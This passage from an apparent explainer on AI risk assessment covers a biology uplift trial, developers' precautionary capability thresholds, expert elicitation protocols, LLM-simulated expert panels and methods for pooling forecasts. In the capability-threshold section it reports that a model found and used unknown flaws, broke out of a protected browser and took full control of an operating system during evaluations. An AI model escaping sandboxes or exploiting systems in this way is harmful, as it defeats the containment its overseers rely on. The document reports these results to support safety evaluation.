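The problem of interpreting failures also affects studies of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

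The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was not statistically significant.

LLMs may still have helped. A result that is "not significant" would be unsurprising if LLMs made no difference, but it might be equally unsurprising if they helped. The interval runs from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to LLMs multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculated that if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size with so few completions would have found a significant difference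 only about 36% of the time.

Other results point to a modest benefit. People with LLMs succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%). When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21. They also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, whose mean estimate was that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight. Even so, 1.4 is a better estimate of the uplift per task than the 1.0 implied by "no effect".

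The trial also provides an upper bound, because its results make an average uplift above 2.6 times on a typical task look unlikely. But this bound applies to novices with four hours of training in using mid-2025 LLMs. Of the participants with LLM access, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, and many struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. More skilled users, newer models or specialised biology tools could produce greater uplift, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

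### Acting on the upper bound

When developers can't establish a convincing upper bound on a system's capabilities, they sometimes treat the system as if it has already crossed a danger threshold. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 provided enough uplift with weapons to need its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

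More recently, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber attack. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

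By 1 September, OpenAI had direct evidence of a capability it had previously been unable to rule out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, although going from these examples to "many" critical systems still required judgement. It released Astra two days later with further safeguards. OpenAI published no probability before or after it had this evidence.

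Anthropic assumes that Claude Opus 5.5 has one capability and also argues for an upper bound on what the model can do. A model passes Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In discussing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

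CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, because it performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold. Mythos 5.1's weaknesses included a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

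This argument rests on the model's failures, so it depends on how well the testers brought out its abilities. Anthropic notes that some of the weaknesses may have been more pronounced in the helpful-only version the experts used. The human evidence was also mixed. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero for uplift. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably distinguish plans by specialists from those by other biologists, all of whom had AI help. No expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to earlier models.

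Independent testing doesn't settle the question. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, but it was studying the model's effect on AI research and did not aim to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds.

There is a good case for acting before a dangerous capability is proven. Tests tend to miss capabilities, so waiting for a clear demonstration could mean releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Safeguards may also cost far less than the losses they would prevent. If they cost $10 million and would prevent a $500 million loss if the model is over the threshold, they are worth adding whenever the chance that it is over the threshold exceeds 2%. A developer that puts the chance at 10% should add them, even though it thinks the model is probably below the threshold.

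But the same calculation shows that "cannot rule out" leaves out the probability. The phrase could describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance, and a different safeguard might be worthwhile at only one of these. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the developer thinks the capability is likely, or check later whether the developer's estimates were any good. Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's initial safeguards to get in the way of legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

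A precautionary decision can also reduce the incentive to find out more. Anthropic says that once it has adequate safeguards, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is sensible for the immediate decision, but it leaves later analysts without a best estimate to compare with the next model. Developers could take the same precautions and also publish how likely they thought it was that the model had crossed the threshold.

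## How are a best estimate and bounds drawn from experts?

An analyst who wants to replace "cannot rule out" with a probability usually has to ask experts for one. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts. Much of the structure is meant to stop them from copying each other or unknowingly answering different questions.

The best-established procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. A typical three-round study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A landmark study of five US nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years. AI developers seldom have that long before a release, so AI risk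 analysts have tried shorter procedures, and some have tried replacing the experts with language models.

### Four questions, asked twice

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a form of Delphi with a single discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) contains the standard instructions for conservation scientists, who often have to estimate things with little data.

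Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see each other's answers, and a facilitator leads a discussion in which they compare evidence and check whether they all read the question the same way. They don't have to agree. Afterwards they answer again in private, and the analyst uses a mathematical rule to combine the second answers.

For system X, the analyst might ask how many of 100 unaided attempts at the network task would succeed. Each expert then answers four questions in this order:

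1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

Experts give the extremes first because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of. An expert who starts with a best guess of 15 may never seriously consider 40. The word "plausible" discourages bounds of 0 and 100, which would be safe but useless. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside it. Hemming and colleagues have found that experts rarely believe this.

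Asking about 100 attempts also gives the experts a quantity with a true value. A question about a single event, such as whether system X will succeed on its next run, is harder because experts would have to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. For single events, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question and ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. This is easier to answer, but the resulting bounds have no confidence level.

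The protocol also does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode. An analyst who wants to fit a curve to the answers has to choose one, and should tell the experts beforehand which one it is. SaferAI, the organisation behind the risk-modelling method described earlier, treats the best guess as a mode because some research suggests that experts tend to report the mode.

### From 60% confidence to 90%

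Experts who choose their own confidence levels produce ranges that can't be compared directly. A common solution is to stretch or shrink each range in proportion to the confidence required:

lower bound = B − (B − L) × T / S

upper bound = B + (U − B) × T / S

B is the expert's best guess, L and U are the expert's lowest and highest values, S is the expert's stated confidence in those bounds, and T is the target confidence. Suppose an expert gives the same numbers for system X as the analyst in the first section, a best guess of 15% with bounds of 5% and 40%, but is only 60% confident in the bounds. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by T/S, which is 80/60, or 1.33.

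| Confidence | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (the expert's answer) | 5% | 40% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 48.3% |
| 90% | 0% | 52.5% |
| 95% | −0.8% | 54.6% |
| 100% | −1.7% | 56.7% |

At 90%, the range reaches zero, and beyond that it includes negative success rates, which are impossible. Analysts can cut the range off at zero, but that doesn't fix the upper end, where the last row implies that the expert is certain the success rate is below 57%. The expert never claimed this, and someone with only 60% confidence in an upper bound of 40% would probably be surprised by it.

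Linear rescaling treats belief as evenly spread on each side of the best guess, with sharp edges. Most people's beliefs have a peak and tails, and the tails make wide ranges much wider. For a bell curve, widening a 60% range to a 90% range multiplies its width by 1.95, whereas the linear rule multiplies it by 1.5. A Beta distribution with a mode of 15% and 60% of its belief between 5% and 40% has a 90% range of about 4% to 72%. The expert's four answers fit this curve as well as they fit the linear rule, yet the upper bounds of the two 90% ranges differ by almost 20 percentage points.

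The four answers also don't show how the expert divides the remaining 40% of belief between values above the upper bound and values below the lower one. The Beta curve puts about 34% above and 6% below, but the expert may have meant 20% each. If the regulator from the earlier example requires extra safeguards above a 40% success rate, the chance that system X needs them is about one in three with the Beta curve and one in five with the even split. Asking the expert for the chance that the true value is above the upper bound would settle this.

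The linear rule fails sooner with rare events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. If an expert with that best guess gave bounds of 0.05% and 2% with 60% confidence, rescaling them linearly even to 80% would put the lower bound below zero. Rescaling the logarithms instead keeps the bounds positive, but the analyst still has to guess the shape of the tails.

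Small adjustments to an expert's range introduce little error. If an expert is 75% confident in a range, it needs to be widened by only 7% to reach 80%, and most reasonable curves would give similar answers. When the adjustment is large, the analyst should show the expert the rescaled range and ask whether they believe it.

### Overconfidence and the wording of questions

The four questions are meant to counter overconfidence, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for ranges that they were, say, 80% sure contained a numerical fact, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges contained the correct answer much less often than that, and some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. The result depended heavily on the format of the question. People did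 better when they judged the low and high values separately, perhaps because each question made them search for different evidence.

In *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-question format on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists. They compared it with a format that fixes the confidence level and asks experts for a matching range. Experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence levels. Across three studies, the four-question ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time after adjustment to a common confidence level of 80%. Hemming and colleagues adopted the format partly because of this work.

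A hit rate of 68% is an improvement, but the truth still fell outside the range about one time in three, when it should have done so one time in five. The participants were also predicting disease rates and animal populations in their own fields, for which past figures existed. Nobody has a record of past attacks by systems like system X, so there is little reason to expect AI experts to do better.

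Other procedures avoid rescaling by asking for fixed quantiles, the values below which a given share of the expert's belief lies. SHELF, a method developed at the University of Sheffield, often asks for the median and the lower and upper quartiles. The analyst from the first section, whose 5% and 40% were bounds of a 90% range, would give a median of about 19% for system X and quartiles of about 12% and 28%. The analyst should then be equally willing to bet on a success rate below 12%, between 12% and 19%, between 19% and 28%, or above 28%. A facilitator fits a curve to the answers, shows the experts what it implies and lets them correct it. In SHELF, after judging privately, the experts discuss their differences and try to agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold.

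Quantiles have a precise meaning, so the best estimate is clearly a median and every expert's range has the same confidence level. But many people find them unnatural. Hemming and colleagues warn that fixed quantiles can be challenging for experts, especially when nobody is in the room to help, and may need extra rounds of checking. Quantiles are the better choice if a trained facilitator can spend a day with a few specialists, because the analyst doesn't have to invent the tails afterwards. The four questions are more realistic for a panel that fills in spreadsheets by email.

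### Two groups and one benchmark

SaferAI has run two studies in which experts applied these methods to AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports the March 2025 pilot, in which experts estimated how much an LLM would help a cybercrime group create malware. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without an LLM, a figure from professional forecasters. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the LLM could solve.

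SaferAI invited 20 experts. Those who took part worked in two separate groups during a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. SaferAI later excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what it was asking. The experts had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half to revise their estimate. The table gives the average of each group's revised estimates, calculated from the published answers.

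| Hardest task the LLM can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% |

On the hardest task, Group A expected the LLM to add 47 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success, and Group B expected 13. The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an LLM that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an LLM.

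This uncertainty is structural, because the two groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles would not resolve it, and they recommend studies that measure uplift directly. The average of all five estimates for the hardest task is 58%, but nobody gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

The discussions had mixed effects. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion, apparently correcting a misreading. On the fourth task, however, Group A's estimates went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, while Group B's went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25. With only one group, SaferAI might have published a narrow range around whichever argument prevailed in it.

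The pilot has other weaknesses. For the three hardest tasks, the published estimates come from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. The experts also asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the LLM could solve a task consistently or had done it once, and they made their estimates under slightly different assumptions.

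The experts gave single probabilities, without bounds, so SaferAI's confidence intervals for the averages reflect how much the experts differed, not how unsure each one was. A member of Group B who answered 38% might have considered 70% quite plausible.

### Nine experts, 50 estimates each

The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), used all four IDEA questions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part, compared with 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study. The nine experts gave two rounds of estimates in their own time, with an online workshop in between. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, led the discussion.

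SaferAI divided a ransomware attack on a small business into ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into the network. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability, represented by tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. A full set was 50 estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers per round, although SaferAI skipped factors that already had a success rate of at least 85% without AI. Hemming and colleagues advise no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day, so an expert who rushed could easily have become careless.

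A few of the experts' answers may be unreliable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five capability levels.

SaferAI checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. It couldn't check whether their ranges contained the true values, because nobody knows those values. For each expert, it calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the width of each range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 means that the expert's widest ranges always went with the largest disagreements, and 0 means no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

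Murray and colleagues take this to mean that some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly, while others may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident. They reason that an expert whose estimate differs from those of eight informed colleagues should usually become less sure. But an expert with better information has good reason to stay confident, and an expert who always agrees with a mistaken group would seem to have sensible ranges.

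The measure of width is also questionable. SaferAI subtracted the lowest value from the highest and left out the confidence level given in answer to the fourth question, so a range held with 60% confidence counts the same as an equally wide one held with 95%. If the calculation mixed dollar losses with probabilities, the dollar figures would have both the widest ranges and the largest disagreements, which would raise the correlation even if the expert's judgement was poor.

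The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and disagreement about quantities grew as the AI tasks got harder. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no such limit. The experts also gave substantive reasons in the workshop discussion. Some thought that barriers other than technical skill kept most newcomers out of ransomware. For example, LockBit, a criminal group, had asked prospective partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, and a better LLM doesn't remove that barrier. Others expected new attackers to work alone with old, publicly available code.

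Experts also struggled to say what skill at hacking puzzles implied about skill at negotiating a ransom. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, someone replying for the modellers said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation, and acknowledged that experts had doubted the relevance of some tasks. A critic guessed that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better. That would avoid relying on a doubtful inference from benchmarks, but it would also hide the kind of disagreement that the pilot exposed.

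### Simulated experts

SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine attack scenarios because they were hard to recruit. Few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well, so Murray and colleagues included LLMs as estimators in their method. In the December study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts, including a network defender, a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst. Each had a written background and a stated bias, such as the defender's tendency to make conservative estimates of what attackers can do.

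On the scenario that human experts had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These errors compound, so if the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars lost per attack were each 70% too low, the expected damage would be 97% too low. In places, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

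The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because people and LLMs started from the same baselines, many of which were high. For example, the baseline success rate for attackers who reached the step of encrypting the victim's files was 80%. Anyone who accepts that figure and thinks AI helps has to answer between 80% and 100%, whatever they know about ransomware.

Lorenz and Fritz ran a more demanding test, using questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's December study.) They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the other systems' results to a panel of five experts simulated by either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, and asked for the missing figure. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true results was 0.87 to 0.95. On BountyBench, it was about 0.82 even when the panels saw only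 anonymous numbers, so much of that success came from patterns in the table. Correlation also doesn't detect a consistent bias, since estimates that were all 70% too low would still have a correlation of 1.

They also compared a simulated panel with human ones. It differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The average gap between Groups A and B in SaferAI's pilot was also exactly 16.6 points, so the human panels were almost certainly those two groups. If so, the simulated panel must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6 points on average. The two groups had only five people in total and disagreed with each other, so the simulated panel's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that it was right.

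### Agreement or artefact

SaferAI's simulated experts differed from each other less than the human experts did. Low spread can be a good sign, because specialists who read the same strong evidence should give similar answers. But it can also mean that one model gave much the same answer under five different expert descriptions. Lorenz and Fritz warn that a single LLM given identical prompts may produce a range of estimates too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty, so they use different personas. It is doubtful that this is enough, since personas change the instructions but not the model's knowledge.

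Several of SaferAI's results suggest that the simulated experts' narrow ranges are an artefact. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts' estimates of total risk developed longer tails, which makes sense because nobody has seen attackers use such a system. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern and was lowest for the best AI systems of the time. The simulated experts also sometimes gave lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though they were told that the AI could do both. Murray and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than they did when ranking them, but the reversals could also be noise, in which case the ranges should be wider.

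SaferAI gave its simulated experts baseline ranges, some of them very lopsided. When the experts thought AI would make little difference to an attack, their ranges should have stayed close to the baseline. Instead, they often returned much narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which cut off the long tail of high values and lowered the mean. Partly for this reason, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage in two of the nine scenarios.

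SaferAI also found that showing the simulated experts each other's answers and asking again did not significantly change the quality of the estimates, so it used a single round. A second round helps human experts because one may know a fact that the others don't, but the five simulated experts were personas of the same model and had little new information to exchange.

Using different models would be a better check, although they may share errors if they learned from much of the same text. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 made similar predictions, and both were close to the truth. That is good evidence for using models to predict benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence for using them to estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware, where the models could agree and still be wrong.

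Analysts should be just as suspicious of agreement among human experts. Group B's two members gave identical final answers on the three hardest tasks, after discussing each for five minutes. An analyst can compare first-round and second-round answers to see how much the experts agreed before talking. An analyst can also run separate groups, as SaferAI did, and look at each expert's own range. If five experts all have a best guess of 15% for system X but each gives bounds of 5% and 40%, their agreement doesn't justify reporting a range of 14% to 16%.

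The formula for clustered test results gives a rough estimate of how many independent experts would provide as much information as a panel. Five simulated experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts. At the same correlation, 100 simulated experts provide only as much as about 1.25.

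## How are several experts' ranges combined?

A panel that follows the IDEA protocol finishes with a separate estimate from each expert, and the analyst has to combine these into one. The rule used to combine them can change the conclusion. In an example below, the same two ranges for system X imply a 40% chance of exceeding a regulator's threshold under one common rule and a 0.3% chance under another.

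### Single probabilities

Suppose one expert puts the chance that system X succeeds on its next run at 2%, and another puts it at 30%. The simplest rule is a weighted average of the probabilities, or linear pool:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The weights sum to one, so with equal weights the answer is 16%. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

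With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 0.020, and 30% means odds of 0.429. The square root of the product of the odds is 0.094, or a probability of about 8.6%. The median of two estimates is the same as their arithmetic mean, but if a third expert says 5%, all three rules give different results.

| Rule | Experts at 2% and 30% | Experts at 2%, 5% and 30% |
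| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 16% | 12.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Median | 16% | 5% |

The linear pool suits an analyst who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. If both are equally likely to be right, the chance of success is 16%.

The median suits a panel in which most people are competent but a few answers may be wildly wrong. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends it because it is less sensitive to outliers. In SaferAI's pilot, the median would have limited the effect of the participant who answered 75% after misreading a question. But it also limits the effect of a minority who know something important. In the three-expert panel, the highest estimate could rise from 30% to 90% and the median would still be 5%.

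The logarithmic pool gives very low estimates more influence than the linear pool does. If the first expert's answer drops from 2% to 0.02%, the linear pool falls only from 16% to 15%, but the logarithmic pool falls from 8.6% to 0.9%. A single answer of zero would make the logarithmic pool zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example where this sensitivity helps. A monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, and another has looked under the second and seen nothing. Together they have almost ruled out both beds, yet the linear pool gives the third bed a probability of only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. The logarithmic pool works well here because each low probability comes from a real check, whereas an expert who puts system X at 0.02% may just be overconfident.

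The logarithmic pool also gives the same answer whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both original experts learn of a test result that is four times as likely if system X will succeed as if it will fail. Their estimates rise to about 8% and 63%, and the linear pool of these is 35%. If the analyst instead updates the 16% linear pool of the original estimates, the result is 43%. The logarithmic pool gives 27% in either order.

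### Shared and separate evidence

All these rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range when the experts have different evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that systems like X succeed 10% of the time, and each of two experts then sees a test result that raises their estimate for X to 30%. Any average of their estimates is 30%, which is correct if they saw the same result. If they saw separate, independent results, each result multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and applying both to the original 10% gives 62%.

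Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a general version of this point in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. A weighted average doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information, so they recommend extremizing, which means moving the average further from the value expected without the evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) show in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that the right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In practice, forecasters often extremize by moving an average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. In the example, that would lower the 30% average even though the evidence supports raising it.

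Analysts of AI capabilities should usually extremize very little, because their experts tend to read the same system cards and benchmark results. SaferAI also gave every member of its panels the same baseline figures. Extremizing makes more sense if one expert has tested the system privately and another has investigated criminal groups.

### Averaging ranges

When experts give ranges, the analyst can average either probabilities or quantiles. The linear pool takes each possible value θ and averages the probability density that the experts give it:

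f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + …

The result is a mixture of the experts' distributions. Quantile averaging takes each level of probability u and averages the values the experts put there:

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + …

This means averaging the lower bounds with each other, then the medians, then the upper bounds. This rule is easier to apply in a spreadsheet, but it can give very misleading results. Suppose two experts disagree about system X's success rate, and each one's belief follows a bell curve.

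| | 5% bound | Median | 95% bound | Chance that the rate exceeds 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 5% | 10% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| Expert B | 35% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| Averaged quantiles | 20% | 27.5% | 35% | 0.3% |
| Mixture | 6% | 22% | 53% | 40% |

Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% range of 20% to 35%, but Expert A thinks a value in that range is almost impossible, and Expert B gives it only a 5% chance. A regulator with a 40% threshold would conclude that system X is safely below it, even though one of the two experts thinks it is probably above. The mixture has two separate peaks, so the whole curve shows the disagreement, but its median of 22% is a poor summary because it falls in the gap between the peaks.

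*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same contrast with two bell curves. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve between the originals. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, points out that the two results always have the same mean. The quantile average is narrower because it leaves out the spread from disagreement about the centre.

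If every expert is well calibrated, the linear pool is too wide, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), so an analyst could justify a narrower range. The review also reports research in which quantile averaging did better than both linear and logarithmic pooling when individual forecasts had large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a family of rules between linear pooling and quantile averaging, but warns that averaging the quantiles of overconfident experts can produce an overconfident result.

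Experts' ranges are more likely to be too narrow than too wide, as the studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues showed, and a mixture's extra width would help to correct for this. The choice of method also depends on why the experts disagree. Quantile averaging is reasonable when experts share a view of the problem and differ only through small errors of judgement. It would not suit a panel like SaferAI's pilot, where the two groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures.

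SaferAI's method produces a mixture of the experts' estimates. On each run of the simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random, with equal probability, and use that expert's estimates for every factor in the model. This preserves the links between each expert's answers. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attackers with a 50% chance. The first expects one successful attack and the second expects 50, an average of 25.5. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, it would sometimes combine 10 attackers with a 50% chance or 100 attackers with a 10% chance, and the average would fall to 16.5.

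### Cooke's classical model

Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises as training but then weighted everyone equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, uses such exercises to set the weights. Experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, along with seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they typically give a 5% bound, a median and a 95% bound. The analyst scores the seed answers for calibration and information.

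The three values divide the possible answers to each seed question into four regions. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the 5% bound 5% of the time, between the 5% bound and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95% bound 45% of the time, and above the 95% bound 5% of the time. If sⱼ is the share of q seed questions for which the truth fell in region j, and pⱼ is the expected share, the model calculates

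2q × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability (a p-value) is the calibration score. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain 16 of the answers, with the misses split evenly between the two ends and the hits evenly around the median, gets a score of about 0.62. An expert who captures only 12, with the same even splits, gets 0.006.

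The information score rewards narrow ranges. It measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a neutral background, such as treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely:

Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the share of the background that falls in region j. The system X analyst's values of 5%, 19% and 40% have a score of about 0.74. A bolder expert who gave 12%, 19% and 28% would get 1.38. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which examines a World Health Organization (WHO) study of foodborne disease, explains that this measure deliberately changes slowly, so that even a factor of two is a very noticeable difference.

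Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and an expert whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight. If the cautious analyst's ranges contained 16 of 20 seed answers and the bolder expert's contained 12, and their information scores averaged 0.74 and 1.38, the analyst would get 98% of the weight. Narrower ranges would give the bolder expert nearly twice the analyst's information score but only about one-hundredth of the analyst's calibration score, so experts can't gain weight just by narrowing their ranges.

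### Do performance weights work?

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. The result therefore doesn't show whether performance weights would also score higher on new questions.

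Cross-validation sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the combined ranges on the rest. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, splitting each study's seed questions in every possible way. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, whose authors had used Cooke's model, presents the results as clear support for performance weights.

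Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a similar test on 33 later studies, with 80% of the seed questions in the training set. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Their ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but their calibration score was about 75% as high. Performance weights therefore scored better overall because their ranges were narrower, though somewhat less reliable. That may suit someone planning a budget, but it is less attractive when missing a dangerous capability would be the worst mistake.

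Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can distinguish good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The calibration score makes this worse because it is a p-value, and p-values for perfectly calibrated experts are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Two such experts could easily score 0.2 and 0.8 by luck, which would give one four times the other's weight.

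Seed questions may also depend on each other, in which case 20 questions provide less information than 20 independent ones would. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

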